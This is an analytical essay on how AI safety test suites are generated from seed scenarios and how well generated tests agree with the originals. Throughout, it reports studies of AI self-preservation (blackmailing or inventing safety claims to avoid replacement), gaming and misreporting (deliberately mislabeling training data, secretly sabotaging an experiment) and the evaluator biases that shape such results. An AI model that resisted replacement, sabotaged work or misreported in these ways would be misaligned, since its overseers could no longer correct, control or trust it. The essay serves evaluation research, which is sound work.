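Some tests preserve the original structure on purpose. In *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models*, Panpatil, Dingeto and Park (2025) replay dialogues they found by hand, with 80% adherence to the script. They count a run as a success mainly when the target responds in the same pattern as in the original conversation.

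### Inheritance without copying

Inheritance is easier to measure when researchers record which examples produced which items. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) did this for software bugs. They started with 170 real pairs of Java methods (short units of code), each containing a faulty method and the developer's repaired version. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 one or two pairs at a time and prompted it to write new ones with the same kind of mistake and the same shape of repair, but different names, subject matter and logic. After validation, 4,275 generated pairs remained.

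The generated code followed its examples closely in some respects. In a side experiment on one type of bug, GPT-4o wrote methods with a median length of three statements when it had no examples, compared with nine for the real methods. When it was given examples and a target length based on them, the median rose to nine. Because the examples and the target length were added together, their separate effects are unknown.

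In the main collection, Eslamloo and Roy counted how often generated and real methods used 13 Java constructs. They detected no shortage of the constructs that define each bug, such as null checks in bugs caused by a missing value. The generator mostly left out the unrelated code around the bug. Of 85 comparisons, 11 showed a statistically detectable difference, and in all 11 the generated code used the construct less. For example, real methods with missing-value bugs averaged 0.46 type conversions, while generated ones averaged 0.07.

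A generator of behavioral scenarios might likewise keep the threat and the means of blackmail but drop the routine emails among which a real agent would find them. The important facts would then stand out even more, which Anthropic had already identified as a problem in its own scenario. Code is very different from office drama, so this is only a possibility to check for.

None of the generated methods reproduced a real one. The most similar pair had an overlap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured by shared runs of five tokens (words or symbols). But the generated methods contained considerable information about their originals. Eslamloo and Roy trained a simple classifier on the generated code to tell faulty methods from repaired ones, then tested it on the real methods. Its score was the probability that it rated a random faulty method as more suspicious than a random repaired one,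 so guessing would score 0.5.

The classifier scored 0.83, but it scored below 0.6 when Eslamloo and Roy excluded every descendant of the test bugs from its training data. Having less training data explains little of the drop, because a classifier trained on a similarly reduced set that still included those descendants scored 0.81. A check for copied text would not have detected a problem in this collection, and it could just as easily miss similarities that scenarios in a suite inherit from a shared original.

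The generated code also had gaps where its examples did. Generated methods were about as long as their examples up to about 20 statements, but only about four-fifths as long when the examples had more than 25. Eslamloo and Roy conclude that kinds of code missing from the examples remain poorly represented no matter how much code is generated. They recommend collecting more varied real examples before generating more from the existing ones. By the same reasoning, a thousand scenarios generated from a few stories about an agent facing replacement may contain little about harm that builds up slowly, or about an agent with nothing at stake.

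### A cause that survived three rewrites

In 2025, the writer nostalgebraist revised the blackmail scenario by hand, keeping the premise and changing much of the rest, as a seeded generator would. The revision started from the version with a threat of replacement and no goal conflict, in which Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in 86% of Anthropic's samples. The writer mainly objected that the original did not match any clear real situation in which a model would receive such messages and do harm by responding as it did.

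In the new versions, the company makes an ordinary business decision to switch one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3 model. The characters behave more professionally, and the timeline is no longer rushed, since Claude had often raised the haste as a legitimate concern. The executive's mistress has a new surname because Claude had often guessed that she was related to the CEO and become suspicious. Two of the three variants include the affair. The writer sampled Claude Opus 4 ten times on each variant.

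Blackmail appeared in one of the 30 samples, but the model accepted the switch without trying to subvert it in only about half. It often leaked the affair to other employees or invented technical details to argue that the switch was unsafe. In its written reasoning, the model almost always treated the switch as something like its own death.

These results separate blackmail from a broader resistance to replacement. Blackmail must have depended heavily on something that the rewrite changed. Ten samples had no affair, so the model had nothing to use as blackmail, but one case in the other twenty still implies a rate between about 1% and 24%, far below 86%. The writer was unsure why, but suspected that the edits had weakened the impression that only the compromised executive was available to make a decision. If so, a small change in structure replaced one kind of misbehavior with another. A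 judge who counted only blackmail would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared, even though the model still resisted replacement in some way in about half the samples.

The resistance persisted after the haste and much of the drama were removed, which seemed to be a demanding test. The writer at first found this more alarming than the original result, which was reasonable given the evidence up to that point.

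However, all three variants kept a passage from the original system prompt telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted the passage from one of the variants with the affair, none of the ten new samples showed self-preservation. The model either let the switch go ahead or emailed someone about a possible attempt at manipulation or about the executive's state of mind, apparently to help the project succeed. The passage had a carry-over rate of 1 in the three variants, so only deleting it could test whether the behavior occurred without it.

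The writer then deleted the passage from the original scenario, and the model still resorted to blackmail. The original's other pressures were enough to cause this without the passage, but in the rewritten variant they apparently were not. A researcher who tested the original by deleting one ingredient at a time could therefore easily conclude that the passage was harmless. The passage becomes decisive only when the other pressures are gone, and making a scenario less contrived tends to remove them. As a result, a seeded suite could consist of varied, believable scenarios that all depend on a passage its developers had already tested and dismissed.

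The samples are small and informal, and nostalgebraist called the work quick and dirty. If the model still resisted 25% of the time after the deletion, ten samples in a row would show no resistance about one time in eighteen. One person wrote the variants and interpreted the transcripts, without a fixed scoring rubric, and tried the deletion in only one of the three variants. The writer also gave no count for the original scenario without the passage, so blackmail there may have become less common without disappearing. The experiment can't establish how strongly the passage affects models in general, but it shows that someone trying to remove artificial cues could carry one through three rewrites without recognizing its importance.

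Gupta and colleagues seeded Bloom's self-preservation benchmark with a transcript from *Agentic Misalignment*. They do not report how many of the benchmark's scenarios contain an instruction like this one. A researcher could generate a new suite from the published seed, count the scenarios that contain such an instruction, and rerun those scenarios with the instruction removed.

### Scenarios chosen for their results

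Anthropic developed the blackmail scenario by trying prompts on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 and revising them to make misbehavior more likely. The team had not necessarily expected the result to extend so strongly to other companies' models, and it did not look for scenarios where those models would misbehave but Claude would not.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, describes this way of working in more detail. The team imagined deployments in which a failure could do harm, wrote them up as simulations, ran them on target models with Petri, read the transcripts, and turned compelling ones into case studies. In the four main cases, models secretly sabotage an AI experiment, help a company founder conceal fraud, mislabel data to influence another model's training, and coach an employee to disclose confidential information.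 For three of the four, the team then ran a fixed scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they were looking for interesting failures, so their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were working with. They call the effect on comparisons between models "adverse selection". For example, they developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models did so once in 220 runs in total. Gemini may well be more prone to this kind of sabotage, but the team did not search as hard for a version that would provoke the others. Tailoring also doesn't guarantee a high rate of secret interference. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered in eight runs but told its human colleagues each time.

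Small details can greatly change such rates. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked information more often in an early draft of the disclosure scenario, which had a more active human go-between. In the revised version, the model leaked nothing itself in 20 runs. A researcher who used the early draft as a seed would probably get a different suite from one who used the revision, even though both would be testing the same behavior.

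Selection was strongest in the labeling experiment. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether the Claude model had followed instructions. They told the models that the accurate label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. But the team had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, and had not searched equally for issues that the other models treat that way.

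They put more trust in a comparison within each model. When they reversed the stated consequence of the label and left the transcripts unchanged, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 17%. Selection alone cannot explain the difference, because both rates come from the same selected transcripts, but it can make the effect larger than it would be on typical transcripts.

A simple formula describes what happens when a selected scenario becomes a seed. Let μ be the average rate of misbehavior over all the scenarios that the researchers might reasonably have written, and let θ be the true rate in the one they chose. If its descendants keep a share h of the difference between that scenario and the average, their expected rate is:

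μ + h(θ − μ)

Animal breeders use the same relationship to predict the offspring of selected parents. With invented values of 5% for μ, 80% for θ and 0.6 for h, the model would misbehave 50% of the time in the generated scenarios, ten times the average for the wider set of scenarios. Generating more scenarios would not change that rate. A researcher could correctly report that the behavior remained common after extensive variation and still badly mislead readers about how common it is in general.

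Rerunning the original scenario corrects for luck but not for how the scenario was chosen. If a scenario attracts attention because the model misbehaved in its first few runs, part of that result may be chance, and more runs will bring the measured rate closer to θ. But θ itself is high because the researchers searched for a scenario where it would be. The scenarios they dropped would be better evidence about μ. Besides the fraud case, Lynch and colleagues wrote scenarios about other harmful requests, including theft in a divorce, coercion in a boardroom, workplace surveillance and stolen model weights. They describe individual transcripts from the divorce and boardroom scenarios. Rates for the whole group would help show how unusual the fraud scenario is.

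Selection can also pass on a useful property. For their main case studies, Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. If the generated scenarios were equally unlikely to raise that suspicion, they would make better tests.

After publication, the bias can reverse, because developers can train their models to behave well in a famous scenario. *From 8B to Frontier* reports misbehavior rates of 0–1% in every tested condition for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs. A suite generated from the blackmail scenario today might therefore make some models look better than they would in less familiar situations. Part of the improvement may come from models recognizing the scenario as a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude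 Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. A model that recognizes the original as a test may also recognize scenarios closely based on it.

There are good reasons to search for failures in this way. Lynch and colleagues want concrete examples of dangers that are otherwise abstract, because developers who have seen a failure can measure similar ones and build safeguards against them. They treat their cases as early warnings to study before agents receive more authority. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the 2025 study and added that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments. If a failure occurs in one situation out of 10,000, a random sample of several hundred will probably miss it, but a single clear transcript shows that it can happen. Selecting for failures becomes a problem when someone generates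 new scenarios from that transcript and treats the rate of misbehavior in them as an estimate of how often models misbehave.

As a next step, Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared versions of their simulated deployments that would measure the same failures without favoring any model family or developer. Fixing the text would prevent further tailoring, but versions built from the current case studies would keep the effects of the search that produced those case studies.

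## How much of the reported agreement comes from showing the generator the originals?

A researcher could measure this directly by generating one suite with the original scenarios in the prompt and another without them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing both with the originals. Most published comparisons include only one of the two suites. They also differ in their generators, subject matter and definitions of agreement, so subtracting one result from another would not be meaningful. But they do show that giving the generator examples doesn't guarantee agreement, and that two tests can rank models in nearly the same order even when the generator had no examples.

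### A question set from 2022

The oldest of these comparisons uses multiple-choice questions instead of scenarios. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 questions in 16 categories of AI risk, such as desire for power and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. People wrote about a third of them, and a language model wrote the rest. One question is whether the target will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review, with a choice between a cautious answer and an eager one. The target's score is the share of its answers that match the risky behavior.

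In October 2024, a team from an AI safety research training program reanalyzed the set. If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measure the same thing, a target should score about the same on both, but the average gap was 14 points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

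Anthropic's researchers wrote about ten examples per category for the generator's prompt. Crowdworkers wrote the human-written questions used in the comparison, so the generator was not shown those questions as examples. The results show that a test generated from a definition of a behavior and about ten examples can still give very different scores from another test of the same behavior.

Some of the gap probably came from defects in the questions and answer keys. The team found answer options with hints attached, including one that told the reader to pick it, and questions repeated more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the entire answer key was inverted. The model-written questions had only two options, so if the 88% figure came from an inverted key, the corrected rate would be 12% and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13. The worst case is therefore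 weaker evidence than it looks, though an inverted key in two categories cannot explain the gaps in other categories.

The team then regenerated the questions with a newer model, keeping Anthropic's examples and category definitions. The average gap fell to 2–3 points, but only after the team had extracted recurring topics from the human-written questions and told the generator to write about them. The topics for power-seeking included the appeal of power, human supervision and the US presidency. The two sets also became harder to tell apart. The accuracy of a simple classifier using embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, fell from 99% to 70%.

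For the final version of their dataset, the team stopped asking the generator to follow the topics of the human-written questions. They had concluded that those questions did not cover everything worth testing, and a judge model had given them a lower average quality score than the model-written ones (7.2 out of 10 versus 8.1). Following the same topics would have reproduced the gaps, so the team accepted less agreement in return for more diversity.

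The close match therefore depended on taking more from the original set. The prompt included a summary of the human-written questions' topics, though none of the questions themselves, so the resulting agreement is poor evidence that either set measures power-seeking well. It is unclear how much the topics contributed, because the team also changed the generator and the prompting method. The questions also test only what a model says it would do, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in scenarios where it acts.

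Giving the generator topics from the originals does not always produce agreement either. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) summarized four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each summary listed subtopics, key terms and format constraints. Using only these summaries, six to eight models for each benchmark wrote a total of 16,669 questions, and ten to twelve models answered them. The generated tests preserved a reference ranking of the answering models much better in some subjects and formats than in others.

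Zheng and colleagues warn that their summaries inherit the coverage and biases of the original benchmarks. The reference ranking could come from either an original benchmark or a consensus across the generated tests. Agreement with that consensus would show that the generators resemble each other, but not that they have reproduced the original.

### Four Claude models in the same order

Gupta and colleagues give the clearest report of agreement after seeded generation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a test of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it should judge neutrally. The target model sees several items, one marked as its own work, and picks the best. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts that mirrored this test, all showing Claude Sonnet 4 favoring itself. They generated three suites of 50 evaluations for each of four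 Claude models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the least biased. Gupta and colleagues describe the order of the four models as "the same" as the system card's in one place and "similar" in another. The rates differed because the two sources use different measures, not because the replication failed. The system card reports how much a model's preference for an option changes when the option is tied to the model, while Bloom reports the share of runs that show self-preference.

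Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random order would match the system card's about 4% of the time. Bloom's ranking is therefore probably related to the card's, but most people would have expected that, because the generator was imitating the card's test. A more serious possibility is that both rankings depend on the shared format. Every generated evaluation was meant to present a subjective choice with one option tied to the target, so the carry-over rate for that feature was close to 1. The match is about as likely if the format explains the order as it is if the models really differ in their general tendency to favor themselves, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. The low probability of a chance match doesn't change that ratio.

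Gupta and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4's measured bias fell when they let it reason for longer, mostly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. This suggests how the format could matter. A model that is good at noticing labeled conflicts would look unbiased in both tests but might still favor its own work when it is unlabeled, for example by preferring text in its own style.

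The full order is also less stable than a single match suggests. Gupta and colleagues measured the consistency of the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.66 across runs with zero to four examples, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluator model did. Unrelated rankings would reach 0.38 or more about a fifth of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased at every level of reasoning, while the other three models changed places. Only Sonnet's position in the match is therefore dependable, and a random ranking would put it there a quarter of the time.

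The match does confirm that four transcripts from one model were enough for Bloom to rebuild a test that also worked on three others. Researchers could use Bloom this way to replace test items that had leaked into training data. Neither version of the test measures whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less biased in other kinds of decisions.

### Generating from source texts

If imitation were the main source of agreement, tests from generators that had not seen the human-written items should agree less with the originals. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to produce new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA asks about the implications of negated statements, and DROP requires reasoning about quantities, such as counting or comparing. They gave the model the Wikipedia passages used for the original questions, along with instructions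 on what a good question should do. They refined the instructions over several rounds and added filters to remove unsuitable questions.

In the final samples, 72.8% of the resulting questions were valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. Gill and colleagues also had 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students compare generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. These reviewers often judged that the generated material followed the guidelines better. But when Gill and colleagues tested five models on only the valid items, the generated versions were generally easier. The scores below show the percentage of correct answers for CondaQA and word overlap with the correct answer for DROP.

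| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place on the human-written version to first on the generated one, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. Agreement was no better on a stricter measure, which required a model to answer the same question correctly for a passage and three edited versions of it. Llama 3.3 went from first place on the human-written version to last on the generated one. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

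The DROP results are more mixed. Scores rose by about 21 points on average, but the five models finished in exactly the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The DROP prompt included examples of nine kinds of reasoning question, based on categories from the original DROP paper, which may have helped preserve the order. A simpler explanation is that the models were further apart on DROP. Their scores on the human-written version spanned 24 points, compared with 11 on CondaQA, so small shifts in score were less likely to change the order.

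Chance may also account for some of the reshuffling on CondaQA. Gill and colleagues checked 114 generated questions in the final round. At that size, a score near 80% has a margin of about 7 points either way, and the five scores on the generated version are all within 8 points of each other. The general drop in difficulty is better supported because it appears for every model on both tests, though it is negligible for Llama 3.3 on CondaQA. It is also more worrying for safety testing, because reviewers who checked the items against the guidelines preferred many of the easier ones. The annotators for ForesightSafety-SAGE checked similar qualities and could have missed a similar change.

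A larger experiment found much closer agreement without examples. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new questions about passages from 12 question-answering datasets without seeing the human-written questions. When multiple-choice questions from five generators were combined, the tested models' rankings on the generated and human-written questions had a correlation of 0.91, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74.

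The rank correlation depended heavily on the generator. For multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.25 with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. For open-ended questions, it fell to 0.61 with the generators combined. Someone using a weak generator could easily blame a poor match on the missing examples.

The human-written questions in this comparison were partly written by a model. Many made no sense without their passage or had no wrong answers to choose from, so Majurski and Matuszek had Llama 4 Maverick rewrite them and supply the missing options. Llama 4 Maverick was also the generator whose multiple-choice tests best matched the "human" ranking. Shared habits of phrasing in the rewritten and generated questions may have contributed to this match, although the results were very similar when two other models did the rewriting.

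In a further test, Majurski and Matuszek rebuilt six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, using only open textbooks. The generator had neither the exam questions nor a list of their topics, but the rank correlation was still 0.83.

### Rankings that agree without shared content

These correlations may not show that a generator can reproduce a human-written test from its source material, because generated tests on unrelated subjects also agree. Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from a paper on robotic prosthetic hands and another from a paper on contaminated AI benchmarks. The rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones, which is at least as high as the correlations between generated and human-written questions about the same passages.

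Majurski and Matuszek attribute the agreement to the models' overall capability. Their models ranged from very small ones to some of the larger systems of 2025, so a high rank correlation is only weak evidence that two tests measure the same specific thing.

Something similar may happen in alignment testing. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviors and found that models doing well on one behavior tended to do well on the others. They call this a general alignment factor, after the general factor in human intelligence tests. If it holds more widely, a suite seeded with sabotage scenarios could rank models as its originals do while measuring little that is specific to sabotage. The factor could also come partly from the method, because one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was the main judge for all the behaviors. In either case, a researcher who reports a rank correlation between a seeded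 suite and its originals should also report the correlation with an unrelated suite, because only the difference between the two correlations is evidence of a specific match.

Self-preservation was an exception. Models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on general alignment, so if a seeded self-preservation suite reproduced its originals' ranking, the general factor would be a weaker explanation. This problem is also less of a concern for Bloom's comparison of four Claude models than for a comparison across many developers, because models from one company probably differ less in overall alignment.

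### How closely do results on a copy follow the original?

Results on reworded prompts give an idea of how much agreement to expect when a new test keeps nearly everything from the old one. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports results on 370 safety prompts, each written in five forms that made the same request. Depending on the model, 12–28% of the prompts drew an unsafe response in at least one form. If the five results for each prompt had been independent, the figure would have been 26–58%.

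Five wordings exposed about as many failures as two independent tests would have, assuming that the low ends of the two ranges belong to the same model, and likewise the high ends. The chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the failure rate per try. At the low end, five independent tries would give 26% if p were about 5.8%, and at that rate it takes 2.1 tries to reach 12%. The same calculation gives 1.9 tries at the high end.

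The rewording was still useful, because between 5.4% and 13.0% of the prompts got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in another form. But a safety team that counted the five forms as five confirmations of a model's good behavior would overstate its evidence by more than a factor of two.

Freer generation can lose the original result altogether. *Agentic Misalignment* and similar studies don't measure how often the cause of a failure carries over to new scenarios, but *Bug2Scenario* (2026) comes close to measuring this for self-driving software. Six language models received summaries of 30 driving scenarios in which the software had failed, along with a label for the fault, and wrote one new scenario for each. Of the 180 new scenarios, 53 (29%) reproduced the failure with the same root cause. A method designed to preserve the cause did so in 65 (36%), a difference that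 could be due to chance.

The 29% is a minimum for how often the generators copied the relevant conditions, because the criterion was strict and a scenario could contain the right conditions without triggering the failure. Driving failures can also depend on exact timing and distances, which are easier to lose in a rewrite than a threat of replacement or an executive's affair. Even so, the result shows that seeding does not guarantee agreement. If a seeded suite could easily have failed to reproduce a behavior, its success is at least some evidence that the behavior persists when details change.

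Few studies directly compare seeded suites of multi-turn safety scenarios with their own originals. ForesightSafety-SAGE comes closest, with an estimated unsafe rate about seven points lower on the generated scenarios than on the expert-written ones. The direction fits Gill and colleagues' findings if a scenario that provokes less misbehavior counts as an easier test. The gap is about as large as the effect of changing one ordinary setting, the limit on conversation length. When Jia and colleagues raised that limit from four turns to ten for a set of 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

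An average can also hide larger differences, because the generated scenarios could be milder than the originals in some subcategories and harsher in others. Across the whole suite, the unsafe rate was 77.9% for scenarios with misleading context and much lower for those about ignoring an order to stop. Jia and colleagues have released their data, so someone could compare the seven expert scenarios with the 60 generated ones in each subcategory. Seven is a small number, but all 12 models ran on every scenario, so large differences would be visible.

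That comparison would still need a second suite, written by the same generator from the same specifications but without the seven examples. If the second suite matched the experts' results just as well, the examples would have added little to the agreement.

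## What can both sets miss even when the generator never sees the originals?

Leaving the original scenarios out of the prompt rules out copying from it, but the authors and the generator can still have shared blind spots. How much they jointly overlook depends on how much each one misses and on how closely their omissions coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for a similar problem, in which two AI models check the same statements and both accept a false one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of failure types that the authors and the generator miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their omissions. The share that both miss is then:

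q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)]

If each set misses 40% of failure types, both miss 16% when their omissions are unrelated and 28% when the correlation between their omissions, ρ, is 0.5. Withholding the original examples from the generator should lower ρ, but several other connections between the two sets can keep it above zero.

### One definition for both sets

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data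 whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the output with that of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

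In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they describe to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Ron and colleagues gave their agents the same specification and traced many joint failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous. Both explanations could apply to scenario writing, where a definition may be ambiguous and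 some failures may be hard for anyone to imagine.

Writing several versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. Likewise, a second suite can expose failures that the first one missed, even if the two aren't fully independent.

In behavioral testing, the definition of the behavior largely serves as the specification. Gupta and colleagues define self-preservation partly as "often resisting shutdown or modification". A generator that receives only this definition will probably write about shutdown and modification, as *Agentic Misalignment* does. Both sets might then omit a model that keeps itself in use by making its users dependent on it. Gupta and colleagues' definition of self-preferential bias covers models that "knowingly" favor themselves, which leaves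 out a model that prefers its own style without recognizing it. The judge works from the same definition, so it might not count such conduct even if it appeared in a transcript.

The same dependence affects how Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom. They created ten model organisms by describing a quirk in each one's system prompt, and gave the generator the same description. Without any example transcripts, Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from ordinary models. This is good evidence that Bloom can elicit a behavior that matches its description, but weaker evidence about models that acquire a behavior in training, because their version of it may not fit the description a researcher would write.

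### Published scenarios in the training data

An unseeded generator, one whose prompt contains no examples, may still have seen the originals in training. The blackmail scenario is public, so a model trained after its release might produce a story about an executive, an affair and an imminent replacement from a one-line description of self-preservation. The carry-over rate could then be high even without seeding.

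The available evidence for this is indirect. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' performance on human-written and machine-generated tests of mathematics and language understanding. Some models did worse, relative to the others, on the generated tests than on the human-written ones, which they traced to human-written questions that had leaked into those models' training data. Answering a remembered question is different from writing a new one like it, but both require the model to have retained the material.

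Choosing a generator trained before the scenario was published would rule out this route for that scenario. The generator and the human authors could still both draw on older stories about machines that resist being switched off.

### Do different models write the same things?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

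Random pairs are an undemanding comparison because they don't share a topic, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that using several generators adds little variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original study's models. They found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, though much less than the first comparison suggested.

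For scenario writing, counts of ideas are more useful than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Across all 12, responses to a plain request were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 3.3 ideas. Asking for originality made the wording more varied and the most common idea less frequent, but raised that figure only to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. An instruction to "be creative", like the one in Bloom's standard prompt, may therefore vary a suite's wording more than the situations in it.

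The responses also contained many rare ideas, which a larger suite is more likely to include. If a generator uses some premise in 1% of its scenarios, a suite of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it and a suite of 300 has a 5% chance. A premise the generator never writes will be missing from a suite of any size.

It is harder to establish whether people's responses would be more varied. Jiang and colleagues collected no human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses through crowdsourcing but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Anyone who pays crowdworkers for "hand-written" scenarios today faces the same problem, and could end up comparing one machine-written set with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models'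 responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Kim and colleagues examined the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the same company had made both. In the first set, having the same developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore share more blind spots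 than one would expect from their separate origins.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families helped only a little. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, moving from same-family to cross-family pairs lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. As the formula implies, two checkers that each make many mistakes will often be wrong together even if their errors are nearly unrelated.

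*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A team looking for failures can keep every distinct scenario that any generator proposes instead of taking a vote, so using several generators could improve coverage even where their agreement is poor evidence.

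### Models tested on their own questions

Another dependence arises when the generator, or a closely related model, is also being evaluated. In the *Silencer* experiments, seven models each wrote tests that all seven then took. Yuan and colleagues divided each model's score by the group's average and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written test. The ratio was higher on a model's own tests by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 10% and 6% of the group's average score.

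Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes an error while writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the error then counts as a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to these errors. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and writing style for the rest. The split is approximate because the team used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators to separate these effects.

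In behavioral scenarios, the scoring rubric plays a role similar to that of an answer key. If a model treats a certain shortcut as acceptable, it may leave the shortcut out of the rubric when it writes the test and take it when it is the target. A model can still score badly on a test it wrote. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage of Bloom's published benchmarks and was also one of the targets, yet its self-preservation rate was 0.85. It is unknown whether another generator would have produced an even higher rate.

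BenchBench's results also suggest that models do not always do better on tests written by their own family. On computer science questions in English, Zheng and colleagues compared each family's accuracy on questions written by its own models with its accuracy on questions written by other families' models.

| Model family | Accuracy on own family's questions minus accuracy on others' |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 points |
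| Gemini | +1.8 |
| Doubao | +1.5 |
| Llama | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 |
| Grok | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 |

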